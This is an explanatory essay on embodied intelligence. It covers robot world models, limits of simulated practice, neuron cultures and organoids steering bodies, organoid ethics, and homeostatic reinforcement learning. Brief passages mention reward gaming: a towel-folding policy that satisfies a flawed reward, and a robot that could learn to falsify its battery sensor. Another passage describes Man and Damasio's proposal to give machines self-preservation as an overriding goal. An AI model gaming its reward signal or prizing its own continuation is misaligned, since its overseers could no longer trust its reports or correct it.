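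In *Genie 3*, Ball and Spencer call world models "a key stepping stone along the path to AGI" because agents could train in an unlimited variety of simulated environments. The Decoder reported that in 2025 Genie 3's sessions lasted only a few minutes, agents had a restricted set of actions, and simulations with several agents were unreliable. Genie 4 followed in 2026 and, according to Rivas and Kumar's *Genie 4 is now available* (2026), added sound and editing in real time. Google opened it to subscribers on 18 November.

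More realistic pictures would help an agent learn to find its way around a house, but like recordings of people, they don't show how much force it takes to open a jar.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, also from 2025, predicts what will happen next without generating images of it. A network called an encoder turns each picture into a code, a list of numbers that describes the scene. The encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the codes of hidden parts from the visible parts. Meta then used 62 hours of robot recordings to train a second network to predict how a robot's movements change the code.

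The robot uses these predictions to plan:

1. A person supplies a picture of the goal, such as a cup on a plate, and the encoder turns it into a code, z_g.
2. The software tries out hundreds of random sequences of movements.
3. For each sequence, the world model predicts the next code from the current code and the first movement, then uses that prediction to predict the one after it, and so on for H steps.
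4. The software measures how far each final prediction ẑ is from the goal, ‖ẑ − z_g‖. It then tries new sequences similar to the best ones.
5. The robot makes the first movement of the best sequence, takes a new picture and plans again.

Here the robot has no policy to update, because it works out each movement by searching. This takes about 16 seconds per movement, compared with about four minutes for a similar search that generates pictures, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models.

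In two laboratories where it had not trained, V-JEPA 2 moved a cup to a new place in 80% of trials and a box in 65%, but when grasping was the whole task, it grasped the box in only 25%. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) notes that people supplied pictures of the intermediate stages as subgoals for moving the objects.

### Larger world models on real robots

Meta's researchers removed that help in *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026). They trained world models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 12 kinds of robot. In tests on a real arm, the planner got only one picture of the finished job. They also tested two vision-language-action models that received written instructions.

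| Model | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |

The comparison is loose because a picture and a sentence are different kinds of instruction, but the failures are still informative. Zholus and colleagues think π0.5 couldn't lift objects because its training recordings from this type of robot mostly show picking and placing, and so rarely include the word "lift". A planner that compares pictures doesn't have that problem, but it did worse on the longest job, where it had to find the intermediate steps by itself.

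The error in the models' predictions fell predictably with the amount of computing used to train them:

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, A, α and γ are constants fitted to the results, and E is the error that more computing would not remove. In simulated kitchens, abilities appeared in a sensible order as training increased. Models could reach a position after about 10²⁰ operations and carry an object after three times as many. Getting round an obstacle took between 10²¹ and 10²² operations, and pushing an object to a target took about 10²².

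Zholus and colleagues calculate that their largest models are already close to the limit E for the current data and training method. Part of that limit comes from the method. They first trained the models to predict only two steps from their own predictions, and planning scores on the obstacle task hardly depended on model size. Training on ten steps lowered E, and larger models were then reliably better than smaller ones at getting round the obstacle.

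*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) combines planning with an ordinary policy. Its model learns to predict codes and propose movements at the same time, so the search starts from sensible candidates. The paper reports that, compared with earlier models of this type, it raised success from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of contact and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks, and planned 32 times faster. The robot still failed more than half of the long tasks.

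### LeCun's case for abstract prediction

V-JEPA 2 grew out of a design that Yann LeCun published in 2022 in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The design has six parts. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and an actor proposes actions. The world model predicts their results, and a cost module scores the predicted outcome, partly with built-in drives and partly with learned judgement. A short-term memory holds the states, and a configurator adjusts the other parts to the task.

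He argues for it roughly as follows:

1. To act intelligently in a new situation, a system has to predict the results of its actions before it takes them.
2. Most details of the world are unpredictable, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, so a system that predicts every pixel wastes its effort.
3. A learned code can leave those details out and keep what matters for the decision.
4. With codes at several levels of detail, the system can plan a trip abroad as a few large steps and work out the small movements later.
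5. Language models predict words and have no such model of the consequences of actions, so enlarging them will not produce general intelligence.

Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) that LeCun regards large language models as a dead end. His company, AMI, has $1.03 billion to pursue world models instead, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

A known weakness of the design is that the encoder could give every picture the same code, which would make the predictions perfect but useless. Zholus and colleagues avoid this by keeping the encoder fixed while they train the world model. Balestriero instead requires the codes to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution in every direction, so they cannot all be the same.

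The second step is plausible, and the difference in planning time supports it. But a model that generates pictures can also form abstractions in its inner layers. Aw and colleagues' network predicted missing parts of the picture itself, and it learned more physics from children's head-camera video than V-JEPA 2 did. Leaving out detail can also be harmful. If a robot's model omits a hairline crack in a glass, the robot may break the glass when it squeezes it.

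Nobody has yet built a system that does the fourth step well. LeCun's paper leaves open how the configurator would learn to divide a job into subgoals. People supplied the subgoals in the 2025 robot tests, and in the 2026 tests RoboJEPA finished only 27% of pick-and-place jobs without supplied subgoals.

The last step of LeCun's argument has held up worst. To plan its moves in the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra had to predict the results of its actions, and it did so in words and symbols, which are also an abstract space that leaves out most of the detail. LeCun could reply that the games were simple and exact, unlike a kitchen, but that defends his design as a good way to control robots, which is a much smaller claim than that it is the missing part of intelligence. Even for robots, the most reliable results so far, such as those from the fleet that packed phones, came from policies that don't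 plan with a world model.

### Errors that no amount of simulated practice reveals

For some purposes, a simulated body is as good as a physical one. It lets a system choose what it sees next, which the passive kittens and passive Atari networks could not do, and learn causes by pushing things. A physics engine calculates contact forces, so it can supply simulated touch, which video cannot. Some philosophers think a virtual body can also ground meaning.

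Physical skill is different because the simulator has to get the physics right. Skild compares its method to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that beat its predecessor 100 to 0 after three days of self-play. Everything learned on a simulated Go board applies to a real one because the rules are identical, whereas a simulated football only approximates a real one. More practice makes a robot better at the simulated game but doesn't correct errors in the simulation.

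Several kinds of error stay hidden this way:

- The simulator leaves out a mechanism, such as the squashing of a ball.
- A real property lies outside the range that the developers varied, like a floor wetter than any they tried.
- Something happens that nobody included, such as a cat walking across the laundry.
- The reward measures the wrong thing. A policy that earns points for lining up a towel's corners may leave the middle crumpled.
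- The simulated robot gets information that a real one lacks. Shao and colleagues' G1 relied on external cameras to locate the ball, so even their real trials could not show whether it would find the ball by itself.

A learned world model has these problems and another, because planning favours movements the model overestimates. Suppose 800 sequences of movements are equally good, but the model's estimates of them contain random errors. The planner picks the sequence with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest error in its favour. If the errors follow a bell curve, that sequence will look better than it really is by about three standard deviations. A robot that replans after each movement can use a new picture to correct itself. A policy that practises only inside the model can't do this, so it can become very good at something that works only there.

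The robotics researcher Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robots to follow the path of language models, which first imitated people and then became reliable through reinforcement learning. He is confident that the winning method will be to copy real scenes into a traditional physics engine, have the robot practise there and then return it to the real world. Practice would still be fast, and each return could reveal what the copy got wrong. For example, 20 real kicks were enough to expose an error that Shao and colleagues' robot could have gone on practising with for 140 simulated years.

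## Living neurons as controllers of a body

Robot fleets and simulators train artificial networks, which only loosely resemble a brain. A few laboratories instead let real neurons steer a simulated or physical body, hoping that the neurons will need less experience and energy than a computer. Some use a neural culture, usually a flat layer of neurons in a dish. Others use a brain organoid, a small three-dimensional tissue that is grown from stem cells and resembles part of a brain.

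### How a dish of neurons steers

Neurons in a dish have no eyes or muscles, so software has to convert sensory input into pulses for the neurons, and their activity into movement. In *Embodied Neurocomputation* (2026), Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs and Honda Research Institute Europe used human neurons to steer a simulated creature towards food on a 6-by-6 grid. The neurons lived in Cortical Labs' CL1 machines, each of which keeps a culture alive on about 60 electrodes, sends it pulses and records its activity. A CL1 costs $35,000, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026).

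Each move has four stages:

1. **Encoding.** Software works out whether the smell of food is strongest to the left (−1), straight ahead (0), or to the right or behind (+1). It turns this number into a rate of electrical pulses.
2. **Response.** The pulses reach neurons in the middle of the dish, and activity spreads through their connections.
3. **Decoding.** Software counts spikes, the brief electrical signals that neurons produce, in three outer regions. One region stands for turning left, one for moving forward and one for turning right. The creature makes the move whose region is most active compared with its usual level.
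4. **Feedback.** If the move earned a reward, the neurons receive five regular bursts of pulses. If it didn't, they receive pulses at random times and places.

The encoding rule is

pulse rate = lowest rate + (highest rate − lowest rate) × (signal + 1) / 2

If the pulse rate ranges from 4 to 40 a second, food on the left produces 4 pulses a second, food ahead 22 and food on the right 40. All the input electrodes pulse together, so the location of the pulses doesn't indicate which way to turn. To score well, the culture has to develop connections that send different pulse rates to different regions. The software's rules stay fixed during a trial, so any improvement has to come from the neurons.

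It is less obvious why the feedback should help, since the neurons gain nothing from simulated food. One theory is that neurons change their connections until their input becomes more predictable. Random pulses would then disturb the connections that produced a bad move, while regular bursts would preserve or strengthen those behind a good one.

### From rat neurons to Pong

In 2001, Steve Potter, a neuroscientist who later worked at Georgia Tech, and his colleagues connected rat neurons to a simulated animal in a virtual room. *First Organoid Intelligence (OI) workshop to form an OI community* (Morales Pantoja, Smirnova and colleagues, 2023) mistakenly describes the animal as a robot. Software sorted the neurons' activity into recurring patterns and assigned each pattern a direction of movement. The animal explored the room but had no goal. Later experiments used physical bodies, including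 a robot arm in Perth, Australia, that drew pictures in response to the activity of rat neurons in Atlanta.

In 2008 Steve Potter's group tried to train living neurons to steer a simulated animal in a chosen direction. Software tested various patterns of training pulses and repeated the ones that worked. The animal learned to go the right way, but the software had also learned which pulses to send, so it was hard to tell how much the neurons had contributed.

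In a 2022 experiment by Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs, about 800,000 human or mouse neurons moved the paddle in a simplified version of the video game Pong. Eight electrodes conveyed the ball's position through which electrode was active and how fast it pulsed. Activity in some regions of the dish moved the paddle up, and activity in others moved it down. The feedback rules were fixed, with a short, regular burst after a hit and four seconds of random pulses after a miss. Rallies grew longer within five minutes of play, but not in cultures that got no feedback about hits and misses.

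Cortical Labs overstates the result when it says on its website that the neurons "taught themselves how to play Pong", because rallies remained short and the designers trained the neurons with feedback. Whether the neurons learned depends on the definition of learning. Zhou and colleagues count any adaptation that improves measured performance, and the Pong cultures meet that standard. Many psychologists would also require the change to last. An improvement over a few minutes could come from neurons becoming temporarily more excitable, without the lasting changes in connections that preserve a skill overnight.

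The word "sentience" in the paper's title was more controversial. Kagan and colleagues defined it as being responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. In 2023 Fuat Balcı and other neuroscientists objected in the same journal that the experiment did not support claims of sentience or intelligence. They had a good case, because most people take "sentience" to mean a capacity for feelings, whereas a program that adapts to input from a camera could arguably meet the paper's definition. Others who cite the work also tend to leave out the definition. Hartung, Morales Pantoja and Smirnova (2024), for example, report in *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* that the neurons "can learn and exhibit sentience".

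### Twelve settings out of 1,296

The Pong experiment did not establish which pulses work best. Zhou and colleagues varied six things: the lowest and highest pulse rates, the strength and width of each pulse, and two settings that determine how long a move takes. This gave 1,296 combinations. They tried these on 16 cultures in runs of 30 moves, then shortlisted 64 combinations and tested each four times on ten more cultures. Five of the ten made 150 moves without a break, and the other five made five runs of 30 moves with two-minute rests between runs. The 26 cultures played for about 4,000 hours in total.

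The cultures consistently did better than the controls with 12 of the settings. Zhou and colleagues compared the best results with those of a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard reinforcement learning program that rates possible moves, as Google's grasping system did. Scores were the share of the maximum possible reward earned. In the unbroken test, the cultures scored 1.18 times as much as the DQN and 3.6 times as much as a recording of neurons' spontaneous activity. In the test with rests, they scored 1.25 and 5.6 times as much.

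A more revealing measure is how often the creature made the correct move for its smell signal. Guessing would produce the correct move a third of the time.

| Test with rests | First run | Third run | Fifth run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1% of results | 39% | 36% | 53% |
| Best 10% of results | 35% | 36% | 42% |
| Worst 1% of results | 21% | 20% | 16% |
| Best 1%, with the regions' moves reassigned | 32% | 33% | 29% |
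| Liquid without neurons | 7% | 9% | 9% |

The last two rows are controls. In the first, Zhou and colleagues replayed the best recordings as if each region had stood for a different move, and the improvement disappeared. In the second, they ran the same software on a dish without cells, which shows that the electronics could not solve the task alone. The empty dish scored 7%, far below guessing, probably because it kept repeating a wrong move. The controls reported for the grid do not include living neurons that received feedback unrelated to their moves, which would also be a useful comparison. The Pong experiment did include cultures without feedback about their play.

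In one reassignment, Zhou and colleagues swapped only left and right, and agreement still rose from 33% to 41%. Most of the improvement therefore came from moving forward at better moments, and the cultures learned little about which way to turn. The reward may explain this, because it depends on whether the smell gets stronger, and the smell depends on distance from the food. A turn on the spot doesn't change the distance, so by the published rules even a correct turn seems to bring random pulses.

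### Luck and the choice of opponent

Choosing the highest-scoring of many settings favours those whose scores are inflated by chance, just as planning with a world model favours movements whose results the model overestimates. If 64 settings were equally good, chance alone would put the highest score more than two standard deviations above the average.

Zhou and colleagues averaged each setting's score over several cultures and retested the shortlist on different ones, so a setting that did well by luck in the first stage would probably have failed in the second. The 12 winning settings are every combination of the three highest pulse rates, two pulse widths and two speeds, with everything else the same. Settings that won by luck would be more scattered, unless the researchers built the group from the best individual values.

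However, the headline scores come from the best results of the second stage, and no third stage checked them. The best 1% in the table must also be individual runs, because 1% of 64 settings is less than one setting. Agreement rose by 14 points in that group but by only 7 in the best 10%, which suggests that part of the larger rise comes from selecting the best runs. Selection explains the rise over time less well, since a run could score well by chance early as easily as late. The cultures probably did learn, but by less than the best results suggest. Running the 12 settings on new cultures and averaging all the runs would give a better estimate.

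The DQN also benefited from selection, since Zhou and colleagues tried about 9,500 versions of it. They compared the same top share of results from the cultures and the DQN, but this favours the group whose scores vary more by chance, which is probably the living cultures.

The DQN is a weak comparison for other reasons too. It had one layer of eight artificial neurons and learned from each move only once, although such programs usually store their experience and reuse it. DQNs also typically need much more practice than 150 moves. There are only three signals and three moves, so a program that kept a table of the nine combinations could try each one several times within that limit. Zhou and colleagues left out such methods because those methods don't capture the learning dynamics of neural networks. Leaving them out is reasonable for a study of how networks learn, but not for a claim that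 neurons are better than silicon.

Given up to 1,000 runs, the DQN reached about 75% of the maximum score. It needed at least 20 runs to match what the cultures had reached after five, which is evidence that neurons can learn from less experience than this program. But they don't learn in less time, because a move and its feedback take a culture 6 to 12 seconds even with the best settings. The 30,000 moves in 1,000 runs would take a culture at least 50 hours, while a laptop could simulate the same moves very quickly.

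### The robot dog and the hive

In October 2026 Cortical Labs showed a physical version of the task. In *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells*, Nield (2026) reports that neurons on a chip directed a robot dog towards a target on a simple map. He gives no success rate and says the technology is not yet fast or efficient.

The neurons almost certainly did not move the legs, because walking requires many coordinated motor commands a second and the cultures in the grid chose among three moves every few seconds. Kagan, the company's chief executive, told Nield that robots are already "remarkably capable machines at their physical control" and struggle more with where and when to act. But if the neurons only choose a direction, they are doing something that ordinary navigation software already does well on a simple map.

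The same month, the company presented HIVE, which connects 15 CL1s. Edwards (2026), in *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers*, gives its scores in a grid task like Zhou and colleagues':

| Controller | Share of maximum score |
|---|---|
| DQN | 32% |
| Best single CL1 | 40% |
| Several CL1s choosing moves together | about 70% |
| Specialist groups of CL1s | about 80% |

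These are big gains, but fifteen cultures together get more practice than one, and combining their choices cancels some of their mistakes. The DQN had neither advantage. A fair comparison would combine the choices of 15 DQNs.

HIVE's other result shows how much combining can do. Seven CL1s raised accuracy at recognising symbols from around 80% to 99%. If seven recognisers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a simple majority vote between two symbols is right 97% of the time:

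sum over k = 4 to 7 of C(7, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2⁷⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.97

Here C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the seven. With more symbols to choose from, wrong votes would split and the result could be even higher. The cultures therefore didn't need to learn anything from each other to produce the gain. The company says the cultures began to specialise without explicit teaching. But Edwards also writes that the researchers divided the work between specialist groups, so it is unclear how much of the specialisation came from the neurons.

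Combining cultures is useful in practice because a culture that performs well one day may do badly the next, and a group can keep working when one member stops responding.

### Reading Braille with organoids

Organoids have also processed signals from a robot's sense of touch. In *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* (Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier, 2026), a robot arm slid a soft sensor over the 26 letters of the Braille alphabet at five depths, ten times each. Software divided the sensor's surface into eight areas, one for each electrode under an organoid half a millimetre across. It summarised the readings from each area as four numbers, which it converted into the number, strength, width and timing of the electrical pulses that electrode delivered. The electrodes then recorded the organoid's spikes over the next half second. A support vector machine, an ordinary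 machine learning program, learned to name the letter from the eight spike counts.

The program named 61% of letters correctly with one organoid and 83% with the counts from three, where guessing would give 4%. But it got 82% when Liu and colleagues bypassed the organoids and gave it the description of the pulses, so the information was already there before the pulses reached the tissue. Using a single organoid reduced that accuracy by about a quarter, and combining three restored it.

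Liu and colleagues argue that the organoids made the system more robust. When they disturbed half of the channels with random noise, accuracy with three organoids stayed at 83%, while accuracy from the pulse description fell to 55%. Deleting some of the values reduced accuracy to 72% and 59%, respectively. However, they added the disturbances to the organoids' responses rather than to their input, so the test doesn't show that organoids can process a noisy signal. Three sets of responses also contain more redundancy than one description of the pulses, so three differently scrambled electronic copies of that description might have been as robust.

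Liu and colleagues are clear that they did not test learning. The organoids received no feedback, and their activity had no effect on the robot arm. Across all these experiments, conventional software did a large part of the work:

| Experiment | What the neurons contributed | What software did |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Activity that moved the paddle up or down | Ran the game, encoded the ball's position, decoded the activity and gave feedback |
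| Grid | Activity that selected one of three moves | Found the direction of the food, chose the pulses, decoded the activity and gave feedback |
| Robot dog | Direction towards a target | Translated the signals and, almost certainly, controlled the legs |
| HIVE | Choices from up to 15 cultures | Connected the cultures and combined their choices |
| Braille | A transformed version of the touch signal | Extracted the features, chose the pulses and learned to name the letters |

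### A culture, a brain and a robot's computer

Supporters of living computers often compare their efficiency with the human brain's, but a CL1 is very different from a brain.

| | CL1 | Human brain | Robot's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of network | About 200,000 neurons | About 86 billion neurons | 3.2 billion weights for the policy π0.5 |
| Working life | Up to six months | Decades | Years, and the policy can move to a new machine |
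| Connections to the outside | About 60 electrodes | Two million nerve fibres from the eyes alone | Cameras, joint sensors and motors |
| Power | 22.7 watts | 10 to 20 watts | 40 to 130 watts for NVIDIA's Jetson Thor |

The figures for a CL1's neurons and lifespan come from Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026), which describes a rack of 20 CL1s at the National University of Singapore. They imply 4 million neurons in the rack, or 200,000 per machine, but IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives 16 million, or 800,000 per machine. The smaller figure seems more likely because Zhou and colleagues put 200,000 neurons in each of their mixed cultures. Organoids die sooner than the neurons in a CL1, and those in the Braille study can remain active for up to about 100 days.

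The tightest limit is the connection to the outside world. Each electrode in a CL1 serves more than 3,000 neurons. In the grid, a choice among three signals or three moves carries at most 1.6 bits. At 6 to 12 seconds a move, that is between 0.1 and 0.3 bits a second in each direction, not counting feedback. An expert typist produces far more, at ten bits a second, and a walking robot's policy takes in more still. Adding neurons would do little to help control a humanoid without a much faster way to communicate with them.

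Claims about energy usually concern the cells, but a working system also needs pumps, heating and electronics. At the brain's average rate per neuron, the 200,000 neurons in a CL1 would use about 50 millionths of a watt. Zhou and colleagues measured a median of 22.7 watts per CL1, so nearly all the power goes to the equipment. Matching the brain's number of neurons would take about 430,000 CL1s, which would draw almost 10 megawatts and cost $15 billion, and the neurons still wouldn't be wired like a brain's.

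Zhou and colleagues contrast their figure with the roughly 600 watts used by a workstation with a graphics processor. They acknowledge that nobody can yet measure how much computing a culture does, so the comparison is weak evidence about efficiency. Such a workstation can run a model that recognises thousands of objects and plans a robot's movements, but the DQN that lost to the cultures is small enough to run on a chip using well under a watt. Nexithon Technologies notes that no published benchmark supports the company's energy claim. Larger systems could share their pumps and heating among many more cells, but that advantage is still hypothetical.

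### Why one culture cannot copy another

A robot's policy is a file, so a server can copy it to a whole fleet, and a broken robot's replacement starts with everything the old one had learned.

Some unconventional hardware allows a limited version of this. Engineers can train a simulated copy of a device and then write the resulting settings into the real one, according to *Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026), a survey of computing with materials from light-based circuits to living tissue. They usually have to calibrate the simulation to each device, because manufacturing differences can spoil the result.

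Nobody can yet do this with what a culture has learned. The skill presumably lies in the strengths of many millions of connections between neurons, and 60 electrodes pick up only the combined activity of the cells near them. Mapping every connection would require killing the culture and slicing it for an electron microscope, and even that would give only a rough idea of each connection's strength. Researchers also can't set a chosen connection in a second culture to a chosen strength. The second culture grew differently, so most of its neurons have no exact counterpart in the first.

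Zhou and colleagues found that their best settings also worked on other cultures. This saves engineers a long search, but each culture still has to learn the task itself. HIVE likewise combines its cultures' choices without copying what any of them has learned.

Engineers could get around this by recording a trained culture's signals and moves and using imitation learning to train an artificial network on them. The network would be easy to copy, but robots could then run it without any living cells, which undermines the reason for using neurons.

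A culture's short life makes the problem worse. A household robot that relied on a CL1 would lose everything the neurons had learned at least twice a year. This is a serious defect for continual learning, the ability that living tissue might seem best suited to provide. It also isn't clear how much a culture retains from one day to the next. Zhou and colleagues avoid the word "memory" and leave the question of how long the changes last to future work.

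### The case for organoid intelligence

Supporters would reply that flat cultures are only a beginning. In February 2022 Johns Hopkins University held a workshop to found a field called organoid intelligence, which aims to use brain organoids for computing and for studying the brain. The participants' Baltimore Declaration called on scientists to explore the idea while addressing its ethical problems.

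Their argument starts from the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, copes with unreliable information and keeps learning without a separate training phase. An organoid's three-dimensional structure is closer to a brain's than a flat culture's is, and an organoid surrounded by electrodes and given good feedback might gain some of these abilities. Morales Pantoja and colleagues report that Alysson Muotri, a stem cell researcher at the University of California, San Diego, thinks organoid circuits could take AI "toward broader aspects of cognition".

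Some participants also want to give organoids senses. Karl Wahlin, who grows retinal tissue at the same university, argued at the workshop that a brain needs input to become intelligent. He and his colleagues were working on a circuit that joins organoids of the retina, the thalamus and the cortex, roughly the path that visual signals take in a person. Wahlin's claim applies the embodiment argument to tissue, where it is more convincing than for language models because developing neurons need activity to form normal connections.

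Muotri's group has also connected an organoid to a spider-shaped robot. The organoid's activity drove the robot's movements, and when sensors detected a wall, a computer sent pulses back to the organoid. Hartung and colleagues describe this work as largely unpublished. It shows that tissue can be connected to a robot, but an organoid's natural rhythms can move a robot without containing any information about walking.

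The workshop set out a roadmap for the decade to around 2032, and nearly half of that time has passed. Researchers have improved the equipment and made cultures available over the internet, but the published tasks are still very simple. Hartung and colleagues list several obstacles to further progress: organoid cells resemble those of a fetus, the tissue lacks the organised layers of a real cortex, and no two organoids are quite alike. Organoids also have no blood vessels, so cells deep inside a large one would run short of oxygen and nutrients. Researchers are developing networks of tiny channels to supply them.

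A more basic weakness of the argument from the brain's efficiency is that a brain's abilities depend on how evolution arranged its parts and on years of development in a body, and neurons in a dish have neither. Having the same kind of cells as a human brain does not by itself give an organoid the brain's abilities, just as having the same transistors as a server does not let a pocket calculator run a language model.

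### Ethical limits on larger tissue

Hartung and colleagues think present organoids are unlikely to be conscious, but the Baltimore Declaration calls on researchers to watch for any form of consciousness and safeguard against it. Similarly, the 2021 guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research asked researchers to stay alert to problems as the tissue became more complex, though they required no special review for growing brain organoids in a dish.

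Nobody knows at what point those problems would begin. An organoid can't report what it feels, and scientists disagree about which features of a brain produce consciousness. The number of neurons isn't enough to go on, because a small, well-organised network might matter more than a large, disordered one. Hartung and colleagues note that some experts think organoids could never become conscious and that others would deny them a higher moral status in any case.

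The ethical questions are harder in computing than in medical research, because the changes that would make the tissue a better controller would also make it more like an animal. These include larger size, a blood supply, senses, a long life and lasting memory. If such tissue could suffer, training it with stimulation it learns to avoid might be cruel. It may be impossible to prove that it could not suffer, so a cautious limit on size or complexity could stop the research before it produced anything close to general intelligence.

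Cell donors have interests too. Someone who gives a skin sample for disease research may not expect a company to use the resulting neurons to steer a robot. Morales Pantoja and colleagues describe 60 interviews in which patients broadly supported organoid research, but their support for work on brain organoids depended more on its purpose. The interviewers recommended asking donors for consent again as the research changes, especially if they were children when they gave their cells. Hartung and colleagues also report a proposal called "consent for governance", which concerns how an institution will oversee uses that nobody can foresee when the donor signs.

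## Living bodies, bodily needs and intelligence

A CL1 feeds and warms its neurons no matter how badly they steer. Some scientists think this protection holds machines back. They argue that a mind needs a body that can be harmed and has to keep itself alive. Organisms do this through homeostasis, keeping their temperature, blood sugar and other internal conditions within the narrow range in which they can survive.

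### Claims about intelligence and claims about feeling

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, object that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves open whose goals they are. A chess program's goal comes from its designers. The two neuroscientists would give a machine an overriding goal of its own, self-preservation, in roughly these steps:

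1. Engineers build the machine from soft materials that the world can damage, with sensors inside them.
2. A neural network learns how outside events affect the machine's internal condition.
3. Signals about that condition do the work that feelings do in animals, by marking situations as good or bad.
4. The machine finds its own ways to stay intact, and so copes with a wider range of surroundings.

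According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, Man and Damasio think advanced thought grew out of resources that first evolved for homeostasis. That may be true of people, but machines may not need homeostasis to develop advanced thought. Feathers probably evolved for warmth before birds could fly, but aircraft can fly without keeping warm.

Their proposal makes claims about both feeling and performance, and the claim about performance could be true even if the one about feeling is false. A robot that drives to its charger when its battery runs low uses information about its own condition, but few people would say it feels hungry.

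The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, writes mainly about consciousness, which he thinks only living things can have. His argument runs:

1. The brain predicts the state of the body in order to control it, and emotions and the sense of self come from these predictions.
2. The same self-maintenance goes on at every level, down to single neurons, which continually rebuild their own parts.
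3. A brain therefore has no clean division between program and hardware, as a computer does.
4. So running the brain's "program" on silicon may leave out what makes the brain conscious.

Seth treats intelligence differently from consciousness because intelligence concerns what a system does. A computer that simulates chess well enough is playing chess, whereas a simulated storm makes nothing wet. He allows that some kinds of intelligence might depend on living material that no computer can imitate closely enough. He also notes that AI is weak at some abilities that seem tied to consciousness in humans, such as learning from little data. GPT-6 Astra's success in the ARC-AGI-3 games suggests that these abilities don't depend closely on consciousness, unless the model is conscious, which is very unlikely on Seth's theory.

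In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner replies that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. Seth accepts this for homeostasis. He writes that a robot with real energy needs and parts that can break could truly regulate itself, but it would not produce its own body as a cell does.

*Artificial intelligence is an oxymoron* (Svensson, 2021) makes the boldest claim about intelligence. Svensson borrows a distinction from the fifteenth-century philosopher Nicholas of Cusa between *ratio*, which sorts things into categories and calculates, and *intellectus*, which handles the unknown and revises those categories. He thinks computers have only *ratio*, and that *intellectus* requires an organic body acting in the present moment. One of his examples is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when disturbed. In experiments by the ecologist Monica Gagliano,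 mimosas stopped reacting to being dropped harmlessly, and still didn't react days later.

The mimosa is evidence that something can learn without a brain, but it isn't evidence that learning requires living tissue. Svensson also relies on a description of computers as machines that follow precise rules written in advance, taken partly from Hubert Dreyfus's 1972 criticism of AI. That description fits the programs of that time much better than it fits networks that learn. Nobody gave GPT-6 Astra the rules of its games, and the critic that Wang and colleagues trained on their robot fleet estimated its own uncertainty, which is at least a modest way of handling the unknown.

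### How a need becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning usually leaves the choice of reward to a designer. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derived it from the body instead. Each internal variable, such as energy or temperature, has a set point, its ideal value. The distance of the whole body from its set points is called the drive, and anything that reduces the drive is rewarding. In the simplest version for several variables,

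drive = √[(h₁* − h₁)² + (h₂* − h₂)² + …]

reward = drive before − drive after

Here h₁ is the present value of the first variable and h₁* is its set point.

Suppose a robot's battery is 3 units below its set point and its motors are 4 units too hot, with the units scaled so that one of each is equally serious. The drive is √(9 + 16) = 5. Charging the battery fully would reduce the drive to 4, a reward of 1, while resting until the motors cooled would reduce it to 3, a reward of 2. If the motors were already cool, the same charge would give a reward of 3. If both were at their set points, charging by one more unit would give a reward of −1. The value of electricity depends on the robot's condition, as the value of food depends on an animal's.

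A robot that maximises this reward also has to care about how soon it arrives. Over a long run, the rewards add up to

total discounted reward = drive at the start − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive afterwards

As before, γ makes later rewards count for less. When it is below 1, the policy that earns the most reward is also the one that stays closest to the set points. If γ were 1, the last term would vanish. The robot could then let its battery run almost flat and recharge it without penalty, because the reward gained by recharging would cancel the reward lost as the battery drained.

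Simulated agents trained this way learn sensible behaviour that nobody specified. Keramati and Gutkin gave an agent a signal before each simulated dose of alcohol, which lowered its body temperature. The agent learned to start warming itself at the signal. When the signal came without the alcohol, its temperature rose above normal, as happened in an earlier experiment with animals. In *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment*, Yoshida (2018) used a single internal reward to train agents to eat food, avoid poison and keep their internal variables stable, in some cases using visual input.

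Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, compared several forms of reward and got the best performance by rewarding the change in drive. Their agents started with low-level control of movement and learned adaptive behaviour from bodily need alone. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, report that the approach also works in real-world systems. They add that giving each need its own learner and letting the learners compete to choose the next action seems to help in complex surroundings.

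A reviewer for the journal eLife objected that the theory doesn't easily explain why people overeat and take drugs, which does nothing for homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin answer that the brain estimates a food's benefit from its taste, and overestimates it when the food is very tasty. This may save the theory as an account of people, but it also suggests a risk for engineers, since a robot rewarded for a healthy battery reading could learn to make the sensor give a false reading.

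### Whether ordinary sensors are enough

Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, gave a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, information about the temperature of its 12 motors. They trained the policy in simulation with 12 reward terms, and only one concerned temperature. It penalised any motor that warmed faster than this limit:

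rate of warming ≤ 0.35 × (60 − temperature in °C)

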